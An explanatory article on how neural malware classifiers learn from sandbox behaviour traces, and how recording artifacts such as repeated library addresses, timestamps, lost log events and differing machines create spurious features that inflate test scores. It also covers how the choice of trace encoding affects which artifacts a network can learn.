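# Interpreting neural malware classifiers: what they learn from behavioural data, and how spurious features are found

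## How neural networks classify malware from recorded behaviour

Malware is software that harms the people whose computers run it, for instance by stealing passwords or by encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Attackers produce variants far faster than analysts can examine them. In 2024 the AV-TEST Institute, a testing laboratory, recorded over 450,000 new variants a day (cited in Qu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*). Security companies therefore leave much of the sorting to machine learning, often to neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them over many labelled examples until the function's output agrees with the labels.

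Some of these networks take the program file as input, while others take a record of what the program did while it ran. The record also contains many details unrelated to the program's behaviour, such as the memory address where Windows loaded a library. A network can base its classification on the behaviour or on these unrelated details.

### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis examines a program file's header, imported libraries, readable text or raw bytes without running the program. This is fast and safe, but malware authors can encrypt or compress the working part of a file, which leaves little useful information visible until the program runs. Dynamic analysis, also known as behavioural analysis, runs the program and logs its actions. Encryption hides much less from this method, because an encrypted program has to decrypt itself before it can do anything. Dynamic analysis takes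 more machine time, however. Qu and colleagues let each program run for five minutes.

*Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of what the log adds. Researchers at the antivirus company Avast and the Czech Technical University collected 48,976 malicious programs from ten families (groups of related malware) and trained models to identify the family. They trained the models on samples from before August 2019 and tested them on later ones. A model using both static properties and behaviour classified 94.5% of the later samples correctly, compared with about 63% for a model using static properties alone. For Emotet, the largest family, the figures were 87% with behaviour and 2% without it, so its developers had evidently changed how their files looked much more than what the programs did.

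Commercial products run static analysis first and behavioural analysis second. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of blocklists and signatures, then static models, then a behavioural detector that monitors only the programs the earlier steps left undecided.

The two common tasks are naming the malware's family, as in the Avast experiment, and detection, which means deciding whether a program is malware or harmless. The Avast collection contains no harmless programs, so it is not enough on its own to train a detector.

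### From a running program to a score

Classification starts with a trace, the recorded sequence of one program's actions during one run. Researchers obtain it by running the program in a sandbox, an isolated and usually virtual machine. A Windows program has to ask the operating system to open a file or contact a server, and each such request is an API (application programming interface) call. CAPE, an open-source sandbox, starts a fresh virtual machine for every analysis and hooks these calls, which means it inserts its own code at the entrance of the system's functions to record each request. It also saves network traffic, screenshots and the files that the program creates or changes.

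Malware often checks for signs of a sandbox and hides its malicious behaviour if it finds any. Bošanský and colleagues therefore made their virtual machines look like someone's PC, with Microsoft Office, Spotify, documents and a password saved in Chrome.

The report is in JSON, a text format of nested pairs of field names and values. A few of the Avast reports exceeded 800 megabytes. Bošanský and colleagues also published a reduced version of the reports, partly because of this size and partly because the full reports contain the verdicts of existing detection rules, from which a network could copy the answer.

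Qu and colleagues print one record from such a report. Laid out more compactly, it reads:

```
LdrGetProcedureAddress
    ModuleName      = ADVAPI32.dll
    ModuleHandle    = 0x76520000
    FunctionName    = CryptDeriveKey
    Ordinal         = 0
    FunctionAddress = 0x76563464
```

A program uses LdrGetProcedureAddress to find the memory address of a library function. According to *LdrGetProcedureAddress* in NtDoc, an online reference for low-level Windows functions, the program passes in a handle for the library and the function's name or number, and the call returns the address. Microsoft's *GetProcAddress function (libloaderapi.h)* describes the same process for the better-known call GetProcAddress.

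ModuleName is the file name of the library, here ADVAPI32.dll, a standard Windows library that includes cryptographic functions. NtDoc does not list ModuleName as a parameter, so the sandbox presumably adds it to make the log readable. FunctionName is the function the program is looking up, here one that derives an encryption key. An Ordinal of 0 means the program looked it up by name rather than by number.

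ModuleHandle is a handle, a number that the operating system gives a program to refer to an object such as an open file or, as here, a loaded library. A library's handle is normally the address at which the library begins in memory, which is always a multiple of 64 kilobytes, according to Microsoft's *What does it mean when the bottom bit of my HMODULE is set?* (2026). That is why the value ends in four zeros. FunctionAddress is 275,556 bytes higher. This distance stays the same as long as the library file does, but both numbers change if the library is loaded at a different address, which can happen from one run to another. An analyst can learn from FunctionName that the program may be about to encrypt something, but can learn from the two addresses only where Windows loaded the library on that occasion.

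Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), whose system *Nebula* reappears often in this literature, write the way from report to verdict as three functions applied in turn:

score = f(φ(ψ(z)))

Here z is the raw report. The cleaning step ψ keeps selected fields and replaces some variable values, such as IP addresses, with shared placeholders (normalisation). The step φ splits the remaining text into tokens, such as "kernel32.getprocaddress" or "0x1000", and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Nebula* has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and keeps the first 512 tokens of each report. The network f then computes a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the program is malware. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the detector flags every program that scores at least τ. Raising τ reduces false alarms but also means the detector catches less malware.

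Quertier, Marais and colleagues (2024), at the telecoms company Orange, built a smaller system on the same plan in *A Lean Transformer Model for Dynamic Malware Analysis and Detection*. Their traces come from Speakeasy, an emulator that imitates Windows in software instead of running it. One of the malicious programs they show asks for the keyboard type, its own command line, the start-up settings and the system directory, and reserves memory several times. It looks up its own file name and copies a file only at the end of the sequence, and the log of file operations shows a new program, sirc4.exe, in the Windows system directory. Almost all the earlier steps are routine ones that harmless programs also perform.

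### The networks

A convolutional network slides small filters along the sequence. Each filter responds to a pattern in a few neighbouring tokens, such as three consecutive calls, wherever it occurs in the trace.

A recurrent network processes the tokens one at a time and carries forward a running summary. The usual variant, long short-term memory (LSTM), has gates that control what enters and leaves the summary. The gates let the network connect events that are some distance apart, though Trizna and colleagues note that it has difficulty with very long sequences.

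A transformer directly compares each pair of positions and computes an attention weight, a number that sets how much information the network carries from one position to the other. A sequence of 512 tokens has 262,144 pairs. To save computation, *Nebula* divides the sequence into eight stretches of 64 tokens and computes weights only within each stretch, which leaves 32,768 pairs.

Qu and colleagues trained all three kinds of network on the same traces and got the best results from the convolutional one. They suspect the informative patterns in API calls are mostly local. None of the three networks starts with information about what a token means. If a trace is simply split into tokens, "CryptDeriveKey" and "0x76520000" are two entries in a vocabulary, and training strengthens the network's response to whichever of them helps reduce its errors.

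### Measuring how well a detector works

Accuracy is the share of programs that the detector labels correctly. It is easy to understand and, for malware, easy to misread. Take 10,000 programs, of which 100 are malware. A detector that never flags anything is right 9,900 times. A second detector catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 198 harmless programs:

| | Malware caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
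|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Flags 288 programs | 90 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 97.9% | 0.46 |

The useless detector has the higher accuracy. The F1 score corrects for this by leaving out the harmless programs that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. If TP is the number of malware programs caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of malware programs missed, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which for the second detector is 180/388, or about 0.46. The same effect appeared when Quertier and colleagues tested a trained network on newer files from their own company. Accuracy was 76%, but F1 was only 0.385. About two thirds of those files were harmless, so a detector that flagged nothing would have reached roughly 67% accuracy.

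F1 still depends on the chosen threshold and on the mix of malware and harmless programs in the test, so security researchers often prefer the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate. They set the threshold so that a stated share of harmless programs, say 1%, is flagged, and then measure what share of the malware scores above it. Kaya and colleagues use 1% and point out that random guessing would then catch 1% of malware, whatever the mix.

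A false alarm rate of 1% is much too high for products. Bošanský and colleagues put the tolerable rate at about one in 10,000. Another layer of defence may still catch a missed sample, whereas a false alarm goes straight to the user, and there are very many harmless files that could trigger one. Accuracy becomes a poorer guide to a classifier's performance as the permitted false alarm rate falls. One version of *Nebula* had an accuracy of 91.0% and another 90.5%, but at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 the first caught 52% of malware and the second 57%.

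### What makes a feature spurious

Informally, a spurious feature helps to predict the label in the training data but not where people use the model. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) give a precise version in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. Their own subject is choosing optimisation algorithms, but nothing in the definition depends on that. Split the input x into two parts, x_core and x_spurious, and let y be the label, 1 for malware and 0 for harmless. The second part is spurious if

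P_train(y | x_core, x_spurious) ≠ P_train(y | x_core)

P_deploy(y | x_core, x_spurious) = P_deploy(y | x_core)

In training, the spurious part helps predict the label even when the core part is already known, but in deployment it no longer does. Suppose a team records all its malware on one virtual machine and all its harmless programs on another, and ADVAPI32.dll sits at 0x76520000 only on the machine with the malware. If a malicious program and a harmless one make exactly the same calls, the address still distinguishes them. On a customer's computer, the address carries no such information. Tanaka and colleagues use the term "shortcut learning" for a model's reliance on the spurious part.

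This definition is relative to a deployment, so a model that only ever classified traces from those same two machines, sorted in the same way, would lose nothing by using the address. The definition is also strict, because a cue that weakens in deployment without vanishing, or that reverses its meaning, does not satisfy the second equation, though it can do as much damage or more.

Malware researchers often use the word "spurious" more loosely. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza et al., 2025) calls a feature spurious if it weighs heavily in the model's decision even though domain experts would consider it useless. Its example comes from static analysis, where networks relied on the empty spaces that a compiler leaves in a program file. This definition is easier to apply than one based on whether a feature keeps predicting the label, because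 it requires an expert rather than a sample of future data. The two definitions can disagree, because the empty spaces may go on predicting the label for years if a malware family's developers keep using the same compiler.

### Artifacts, common behaviour and harmful behaviour

A feature that looks suspicious to an analyst may be an artifact of recording, meaning that it comes from the data collection rather than from the program's behaviour. The value of ModuleHandle is one such artifact. Another is a trace that ends early because the emulator reached a function it could not emulate. This happened often enough with Speakeasy that Quertier and colleagues discarded all reports under four kilobytes.

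A program that calls NtDelayExecution actually pauses, so delayed execution is real behaviour, although discussions of spurious features often group it with artifacts. Malware often pauses to outlast the few minutes that a sandbox allows it, but many harmless programs also wait for things. Qu and colleagues regard such delays as common in malware generally, not as a core characteristic of Trojans, which are malware that poses as something useful. They contrast delays with installing system hooks, which can capture what the user does.

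In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) built a tool that recognises 53 techniques for evading analysis and ran it on 183,340 programs, with harmless software as a control group. Four of the techniques were so often used for legitimate purposes that their presence is not a reliable sign of evasion. For example, malware may check the number of processors because many sandboxes have only one, but an ordinary program may check it to decide how many tasks to run in parallel.

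Such behaviour is still evidence of malware, though weak. *An In-kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks* (2025) reviews work which found that legitimate programs use evasive techniques less often than malware does. If this difference persists on users' computers, the behaviour still carries information about the label and is not spurious in the formal sense. But a detector that relies on it heavily will misclassify some legitimate programs as malware.

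A classifier can also learn the harmful behaviour itself, such as encrypting the victim's documents or sending captured keystrokes to a stranger. A detector that has learned this behaviour is the most likely to recognise new malware, because the author cannot remove the behaviour without defeating the program's purpose. A single call is rarely enough to identify malware, since backup software also encrypts files and some accessibility tools also hook the keyboard. Malware differs from these programs in its combination of calls and in what it applies them to.

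A short run of tokens can also contain both a behaviour and an artifact. Quertier and colleagues counted the most frequent runs of three tokens in one of their training sets. The run "kernel32 getprocaddress 0x7000000" ranked first in the malware but third in the harmless programs, while in a second dataset it ranked first in both. Looking up a function is real and very common behaviour. The number is in the position of the call's library handle, so it is an address in the emulator's memory. Quertier and colleagues suspect that the uneven counts biased their network and partly explain its poor results on other datasets. They also retrained the network on calls without any arguments, which removed the number, and its F1 on the second dataset fell from 0.76 to 0.20. Because this also removed file paths and other informative arguments, the result does not show what the number alone contributed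 or confirm the suspected bias.

Their network reached 97% accuracy on held-out files from its own training collection, which made it look sound. If the same people record training and test data in the same way, whatever predicts the label in the training data also predicts it in the test data. The first of the two equations then holds for the test set as well, and a network that uses the spurious part will score at least as well as one that ignores it. Bošanský and colleagues saw a similar effect with time instead of recording conditions. Their static model's accuracy was well above 95% when they split the collection at random, but about 63% on later samples. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) reports that static classifiers with high accuracy relied mostly on compiler traces, signs of compression and similar file properties. The behavioural detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested did far worse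 on real users' computers than in the sandbox. A high test score therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned to recognise theft, a pause or the location where ADVAPI32.dll was loaded, and finding out requires another kind of evidence.

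## How recording conditions come to predict the label

A detail of the recording helps a classifier only if many traces share it and most of those traces have the same label. A disk name that appears in every trace, malicious or harmless, carries no information about the label. A number that appears in a single trace can help a network memorise that trace but not classify a new one.

Such details often correlate with the label because researchers record malware and harmless programs in different places. Malware has to run on an isolated machine to prevent harm, whereas harmless software behaves most naturally on an ordinary computer with a person using it. Public data is also scarce, and *Trident* (2026) gives this as the main reason machine-learning researchers have been slow to adopt behavioural features. A team that downloads the Avast malware reports, for example, has to get its harmless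 traces elsewhere.

Sandboxes and real computers differ even when they run the same version of Windows. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) reports that sandboxes are often freshly restored and nearly empty, while real computers accumulate browser history, event logs and user files. Earlier work that it cites used such signs of wear to tell the two apart with 92.86% accuracy. These signs affect what any program finds when it runs, so they can appear in its trace.

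### Module addresses and restored snapshots

On Windows XP, the address of a system library was little help in identifying which computer a trace came from, because Windows loaded each library at a preferred address whenever it could. In Service Pack 3, this address was 0x7c800000 for kernel32, which almost every program uses. Attackers who exploited a memory error therefore knew where to find useful code. Windows Vista introduced address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which loads libraries at unpredictable addresses.

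Marcho (2008), in *WS2008*, writes that Windows picks one of 256 starting addresses early in boot and then packs the libraries into memory below it. Raymond Chen (2017), in *Does ASLR relocate all DLLs by the same offset?*, writes instead that each library gets an independent pseudo-random address. Both work for Microsoft, and the details of their descriptions are hard to reconcile. For a classifier, how long an address lasts matters more than how Windows chooses it.

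A library's address on Windows usually stays the same until the next reboot. Thompson (2020), in *Six Facts about Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows*, explains that Windows assigns the address when a program first uses the library, then gives the same address to every other program, even under another user's account. This saves memory, because programs can share one copy of a library only if it has the same address in all of them. If every program stops using a library, Windows can assign it a new address when a program next loads it, although Thompson found that Windows 10 may keep the old one for a while. This rarely affects the core system libraries, because some program is nearly always using them.

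A sandbox can reuse a single Windows boot for years. The operator prepares a virtual machine and saves a snapshot, a copy of its state, which the sandbox restores before each analysis. CAPE's *Saving the Virtual Machine* and the section of the same name in the manual for Cuckoo, an older sandbox, both tell the operator to take the snapshot with Windows fully booted and running. Because such a snapshot includes the contents of memory, restoring it resumes the same boot at the same moment instead of starting Windows again, and the libraries are already at their addresses. Every program analysed from that snapshot can therefore find ADVAPI32.dll at the same address, such as 0x76520000.

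The repetition can spread to several analysis machines if they share a snapshot, and DRAKVUF Sandbox's *Managing snapshots* explains how to export one for this purpose. Cloud engineers can face the same problem when they start many virtual machines from one snapshot to save time. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that such copies may share a memory layout, which can defeat the randomisation, and suggests making new snapshots periodically.

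The CAPE and Cuckoo manuals also describe a setup for the XenServer virtualisation software that resets the disk and boots Windows for each analysis, which gives the libraries new addresses every time. When a sandbox instead resumes a running machine, the address of every loaded library repeats across analyses, as does every FunctionAddress in that library.

### What one repeated address does to a test score

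Suppose a team has 1,000 malware traces, all recorded from one snapshot and all containing a certain library's address, A. It also has 1,000 harmless traces, of which 50 contain A, perhaps because the team recorded those 50 on the same snapshot before moving to other machines. (If each harmless trace came from a separate boot and all 256 addresses were equally likely, only about four would contain A by chance.)

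| | Contains A | Does not contain A |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1,000 | 0 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 |

The rule "A means malware" gives the right answer for 1,000 malicious and 950 harmless programs:

accuracy = (1,000 + 950) / 2,000 = 97.5%

The rule catches all the malware, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It will do about equally well on a random fifth of the traces set aside for testing.

The team then installs an update, reboots the virtual machine and saves a new snapshot, in which the library has a different address. When the team reruns the same 1,000 malicious programs, they behave exactly as before, but the rule flags none of them. If A is also absent from the harmless traces, the rule labels all 2,000 programs harmless, and its accuracy is 50%. On a customer's computer that loaded the library at A, the rule would flag every program whose trace contained the address, including the harmless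 ones.

A network trained on the original traces could also learn something about behaviour, but training would do little to encourage this. Once the network uses A, it misclassifies only 50 of the 2,000 programs, so learning about behaviour can correct only those 50 mistakes. A behavioural pattern that is right 90% of the time is less useful in training than the address, even though the pattern would carry over to other computers.

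Stronger address randomisation makes this problem worse. Thompson reports that Windows randomises only 8 bits of an address in 32-bit programs, which gives 256 possible values, but 17 to 19 bits in 64-bit programs, which gives at least 131,072. With that many values, two separate boots are very unlikely to produce the same address, so the address identifies the snapshot almost perfectly.

### Handles, process numbers and names

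Handles for files and registry keys (entries in the Windows settings database) are small numbers that Windows assigns separately within each process and reuses once they are free. Their values depend on how many objects the program and its libraries have already opened, so they partly reflect the program's behaviour. But a different version of Windows or an extra security product can shift them all.

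Process numbers are assigned across the whole system, so they depend on what else is running. A restored snapshot starts with the same processes running and the same numbers free, so the analysed program is likely to get one of a few numbers each time. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes the general problem that copying a machine's memory also copies the state that programs use to generate supposedly unique values. If that state includes a random number generator, even randomly generated file names can recur from run to run. Names that do not recur are less of a danger, because a network can only memorise them.

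File paths mix several of these details. Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues (2023), in *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, print this one from a malware log:

```
/Device/HarddiskVolume2/Users/puma-4/AppData/Local/Temp/nsb83A0.tmp
```

The 2 in HarddiskVolume2 is the number Windows gave to a section of the disk, puma-4 is the user account on the recording machine, and nsb83A0.tmp looks like an automatically generated name. Only the middle of the path reveals much about behaviour, by showing that the program used the folder for temporary files. In this collection, the malware logs always contained HarddiskVolume2 and the harmless logs always contained HarddiskVolume3, because the first were recorded on a virtual machine and the second on a physical one. A classifier could therefore have got every label right from that digit alone. The logs also had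 a field called KeyObject, which held the memory address of a registry key. Gwak and colleagues noticed both problems when they inspected the data, and removed the fields before training.

Removing details of the sandbox from the data is harder when the malware copies them into its own actions. Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012), in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, ran 10,670 malware samples and examined their network traffic. In 34.7% of the active families, at least one sample sent out the sandbox's internet address, its network card's address, its Windows user name or its exact Windows version in readable form. One in five samples of the Katusha family sent the user name to the server that controlled it. Sending out a victim's user name is malicious behaviour that a classifier should learn, but the same message also contains the sandbox's particular user name,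 which is an artifact.

### Labels in file names and dates

Sometimes a sandbox report contains the label itself. In *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data*, Pevný, Lisý and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to separate malware from harmless programs using reports from the Cuckoo sandbox. The file names in these reports included the correct class. A network could have scored perfectly by reading the class from the file name, so they replaced the names with an uninformative token before training.

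Pevný and colleagues found that timestamps in the reports also revealed the label. They had developed a method that searches a report for the smallest part that still gets the same verdict from the network. They applied it to 60 reports from a collection in which the largest report was a gigabyte, with over 50 million entries. The smallest part was generally a single entry, such as the analysis start time, 18:41:34 on 18 July 2019. The malware and the harmless programs came from different periods, so the date was enough to separate them. After normalising every time-related field and retraining the network, they found the new explanations meaningful.

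A date like this cannot help in deployment, because every new program runs after the training data ends. Even a careful team can easily miss such an artifact. Pevný and colleagues had looked for leaks and removed one, but the network learned to use another in a part of the report unrelated to the program.

### Lost events and mismatched machines

Gwak and colleagues' experiments show that artifacts can remain in the data even when a classifier receives no field values. They recorded programs with Event Tracing for Windows, the operating system's built-in logging system, and counted how often each type of event occurred, such as reading a file or opening a registry key. These counts were the only input to their classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The faults were in the data, so they could affect a neural network too.

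Gwak and colleagues' first collection contained 700 malicious programs, recorded in a virtual machine with a simulated network, and 699 harmless ones, including Word, PowerPoint and Chrome, recorded on ordinary Windows 10 machines. The forest classified the test programs with 100% accuracy. To see why, they used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into contributions from its input features. The file and registry counts contributed most, and these counts were all zero for the harmless test programs.

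Word cannot even start without opening files, so the logs had to be incomplete. The programs had generated events faster than the logging system could save them, and new events had overwritten old ones. In many harmless logs, about half of what remained were events about processes and threads. The problem was worse for large applications. The forest had learned that a program whose log shows no file activity is harmless, which was a fact about the logger. (Malware that detects a sandbox and quits can cause the opposite association, between very short traces and malware.)

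To lose fewer events, Gwak and colleagues sent the logs to a database instead of straight to disk and recorded only the program under study and any processes started after it. They then recorded the harmless programs again. They still lost some events, but the forest now reached 99.6% using only 11 of the 71 event types.

The second collection contained 148 malicious and 148 harmless scripts for PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. Accuracy was again 100%, and again there was an obvious cause. Four types of file event had much higher counts in the harmless scripts. Gwak and colleagues recorded all the scripts again, this time running both classes in the same environment, and most of the contrast disappeared:

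| Average count per script | Harmless, first recording | Malicious, first recording | Harmless, same environment | Malicious, same environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query extended attributes | 78.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| File system control | 235 | 23.4 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
| Query security | 293 | 31.8 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| Create name | 244 | 33.2 | 51.9 | 151 |

In the first recording, harmless scripts queried extended attributes (additional information stored with a file) over 50 times as often as malicious ones. In the second, they did so slightly less often than malicious ones. Differences between the two groups generally shrank in the second recording, but the difference in "create name" events reversed, with malicious scripts producing about three times as many as harmless ones. This may reflect a real difference in behaviour, but the malicious counts varied so widely (with a standard deviation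 of 160) that a few scripts could account for it.

A single shared environment can still leave its own marks on every trace, so Gwak and colleagues recorded the scripts again in several environments. Accuracy fell from 100% to 85%. The drop may not all have come from removing the artifact, because differences between machines also make classification harder. But there is good reason to distrust the original 100%, because no classifier could reliably predict some of the labels from behaviour alone. One script labelled "malicious" only prints the sentence "My voice is my passport, verify me." Another clears the computer's event logs, which attackers do to hide their tracks and administrators do as routine maintenance. Gwak and colleagues found these scripts by examining the forest's mistakes and excluded them from the training data.

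The results for the scripts also cast doubt on the 99.6% for ordinary programs. Gwak and colleagues describe re-recording only the harmless programs, so the malware logs still came from a virtual machine and the harmless ones from physical machines. The 11 event types behind the 99.6% include all four from the table above, which had distinguished the environments in the scripts. The remaining loss of events may also have affected the two classes unequally. Gwak and colleagues take the malware logs' larger average size, 13,134 entries against 8,921, as a sign that malware is more active, but lost events could produce the same difference.

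Some of the accuracy may be genuine, because Word and Chrome are very different from typical malware. Running the harmless programs in the virtual machine used for the malware would help to check this. If the forest then flagged Word, it would have learned to recognise the machine. Without such a test, we can't tell from the 99.6% how well the forest recognises malware.

### Advice on collecting traces

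Security researchers have long warned about these problems. Rossow and colleagues reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware and found that only 28% discussed or removed artifacts. Of seven papers that tested detection under real-world conditions, five merged malware traces from a sandbox into recordings from real systems. Rossow and colleagues advise against basing real-world evaluations on such mixtures, because differences such as network speed can make the malware stand out.

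Rossow and colleagues also recommend that researchers report when and on what system each sample ran, and explain which aspects of a trace their model uses. They want researchers to examine a detector's correct detections as well as its mistakes, which researchers normally investigate. A detector may find hundreds of infected computers by relying on one artifact, and its error rate would not reveal this.

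*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. It found that 90% used data that misrepresented the real problem, at least to some extent, and that 20% had spurious correlations. The 20% figure may be too low, because when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions, the reviewers often could not tell whether the model used spurious correlations.

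Arp and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Android apps. About 80% of the apps in a large public collection come from Google Play, but an app flagged by at least ten virus scanners has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese app market. A researcher who samples without regard to origin will therefore tend to get harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese markets. The team trained a classifier on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese markets, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps made up most of the data.

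The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned to distinguish between app stores. Malware that gets past Google's checks may also be harder to detect, which could explain some of the drop. Arp and colleagues advise researchers not to mix data from incompatible sources, and to define a system's purpose in advance because it determines which correlations count as spurious.

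For behavioural traces, following this advice means running both classes on the same machines, during the same period and with the same logging. The address A would then be equally common in malware and harmless traces, so it would no longer predict the label. Using many machines, as Gwak and colleagues recommend, makes it harder for a network to rely on the peculiarities of any one of them. This matters even when both classes come from the same sandbox. Kaya and colleagues found that related malware samples produce very similar traces there, so a network can learn details that all of a family's traces share in that sandbox but not on other computers.

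The advice is hard to follow completely. Researchers cannot infect people's computers to obtain realistic malware traces, and harmless programs do little in a sandbox if nobody is using them. In Rossow and colleagues' survey, only one of the 36 papers described a serious attempt to simulate a user. Word left idle for five minutes leaves a very different trace from Word being used to write a letter, and a network trained on idle programs could learn that inactivity means a program is harmless.

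## How the encoding of a trace decides what a network can learn

Researchers who cannot record malware and harmless programs under the same conditions can still remove many artifacts before training. A network receives only numbers computed from the trace, so it can memorise an address only if different addresses produce different numbers. For example, in the record from the Avast data, a program looks up CryptDeriveKey in ADVAPI32.dll. Suppose the library is loaded at 0x76520000 in every trace from one snapshot and at 0x74A00000 on another machine.

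### Bytes, words and word pieces

The simplest encoding gives the network the text of the record byte by byte, which loses nothing. The two addresses differ in three of their ten characters ("652" against "4A0"), which is enough to tell the machines apart. But the encoding is long. The record takes 135 bytes without punctuation, so an input of 512 positions holds fewer than four such calls.

Splitting the text at spaces turns the same record into 11 words, so 512 positions hold 46 calls. But every word in the vocabulary needs its own set of adjustable numbers, so developers keep only the most frequent words and replace all others with a shared "unknown" token. This removes addresses that occur in a single trace, which could not have helped with new traces, but keeps an address that recurs in a thousand traces from one snapshot and can predict the label. If the harmless traces come from many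 different boots, most of their addresses are rare enough to become "unknown", and "ModuleHandle unknown" is then a sign of a harmless program.

Qu and colleagues tried this method with vocabularies of 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000 words. Accuracy rose from 87.5% to 94.0% and then 94.8%, while F1, averaged equally over the classes, rose only from 0.874 to 0.897. The scores don't show which of the added words helped. They could have been meaningful file names, repeated addresses or both.

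Byte pair encoding (BPE) is a compromise between bytes and words. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Trizna and colleagues also include every possible byte as a token, so that any text can be represented.

BPE merges 0x76520000 into a single token if it is frequent enough, but if it is rare, BPE might split it into "0x76", "52" and "0000". The first piece places the library within a 16-megabyte stretch of memory. The addresses of CryptDeriveKey (0x76563464) and the library's other functions begin with the same digits. A network that has learned to associate "0x76" with malware can therefore apply that association to a function address it has never encountered, which it could not do if each address were encoded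 as a whole word.

### Feature hashing

Feature hashing needs no vocabulary. It gives each call a short row of numbers, or slots, and uses a fixed function to decide which slot each piece of information goes into. Zhang, Qi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Malware Analysis with Feature Engineering and Feature Learning*, adapted the method to the arguments of API calls. For numeric arguments, the content of slot i is

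φ_i = Σ ξ(name_j) · log(|value_j| + 1), summed over all arguments j with h(name_j) = i

The function h turns a field name into a slot number, ξ turns the name into +1 or −1, and log is the natural logarithm, which keeps very large values from dominating. Because the name determines the slot, the value 22 in a field called "port" normally goes into a different slot from 22 in a field called "size". If two names share a slot, their contributions add up. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009) introduced the signs so that these collisions would not bias the result in one direction.

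Zhang and colleagues describe each call with 102 numbers, 16 of them for integers, and leave out virtual addresses as relatively unimportant. Qu and colleagues added 20 slots for addresses. Suppose that ModuleHandle has one of these to itself, with the sign +1. The two addresses then become:

```
log(0x76520000 + 1) = log(1,985,085,441) ≈ 21.4089
log(0x74A00000 + 1) = log(1,956,642,817) ≈ 21.3945
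```

The addresses are 28 million bytes apart, but their encoded values differ by only 0.0144, or less than 0.1%. A network can still tell from the slot that the call has a ModuleHandle and roughly how large its value is. That size can also carry information about the recording. In a 64-bit program, system libraries typically sit near 0x7FFE00000000, which is encoded as about 32.6, so a network could easily tell 64-bit traces from 32-bit ones.

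The encoding can also lose the other two numeric fields in the record. Ordinal is 0, and log(0 + 1) is also 0, so the slot looks the same as if the call had no such field. FunctionAddress becomes 21.4091. If it shares a slot with ModuleHandle and has the opposite sign, the two almost cancel, leaving 0.00014. With 20 slots, the two names have a one in 20 chance of sharing a slot.

Hashing makes an address harder to memorise, but it does not erase it. A difference of 0.0144 is far above the rounding error of the numbers that networks normally use. Whether a network can exploit it depends largely on how the network rescales its input. Zhang and colleagues' network begins with batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each slot over a batch of training examples and divides by its standard deviation. Imagine giving such a network the two addresses:

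- If half the calls have no ModuleHandle, their slot contains 0 and the others contain about 21.4. The standard deviation is about 10.7, and the two addresses end up only 0.0013 apart.
- If every call has a ModuleHandle and the two addresses are equally common, the standard deviation is only 0.0072. The addresses can then end up as much as two units apart, which makes them easy to separate.

Real traces contain many kinds of calls, so they are closer to the first case. This gives some support to Qu and colleagues' recommendation to use feature hashing for handles and addresses, but developers should not rely on hashing to remove an artifact.

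Rounding integers is safer. *Fast and Efficient Malware Detection with Joint Static and Dynamic Features* (2022) describes a method that sorts integers into logarithmic bins, combines each bin with the API call's name, and hashes the result into one of 1,048,576 slots. If each bin spans one power of two, both addresses fall in the bin between 2³⁰ and 2³¹ and become identical.

A hand-designed encoding can also lose useful information. Zhang and colleagues encode file paths, library names, registry keys, web addresses and IP addresses in detail. CryptDeriveKey is none of these, so it affects only summary statistics, such as the number of strings and their average length. The encoding therefore discards almost all of the most informative field in the record, which a word-based encoding would have kept if it was common enough.

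### What *Nebula* removes

In *Nebula*'s cleaning step, Trizna and colleagues first discard most of the report and keep only four kinds of information:

- the names, arguments and return codes of API calls
- the type and path of each file operation
- the port and server name of each network connection
- the type of each registry access and the key involved

This reduces the number of distinct tokens in the training reports from nearly 8 million to about 2.5 million. The vocabulary of 50,000 covers only 2% of these, so the rest still become "unknown" when *Nebula* splits the text at spaces.

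They then normalise the remaining values. They replace every MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents) with a placeholder for its type. An IP address becomes one of four placeholders, depending on whether it is a loopback address (the computer's own), private, public or in the newer IPv6 format. Domain names with common endings such as .com or .net share one placeholder. In file paths, they expand Windows abbreviations such as %windir% into full paths, then replace drive letters and user names. Even after this, the data contained more than 6,000 different file paths, and only about 400 of them occurred more than once.

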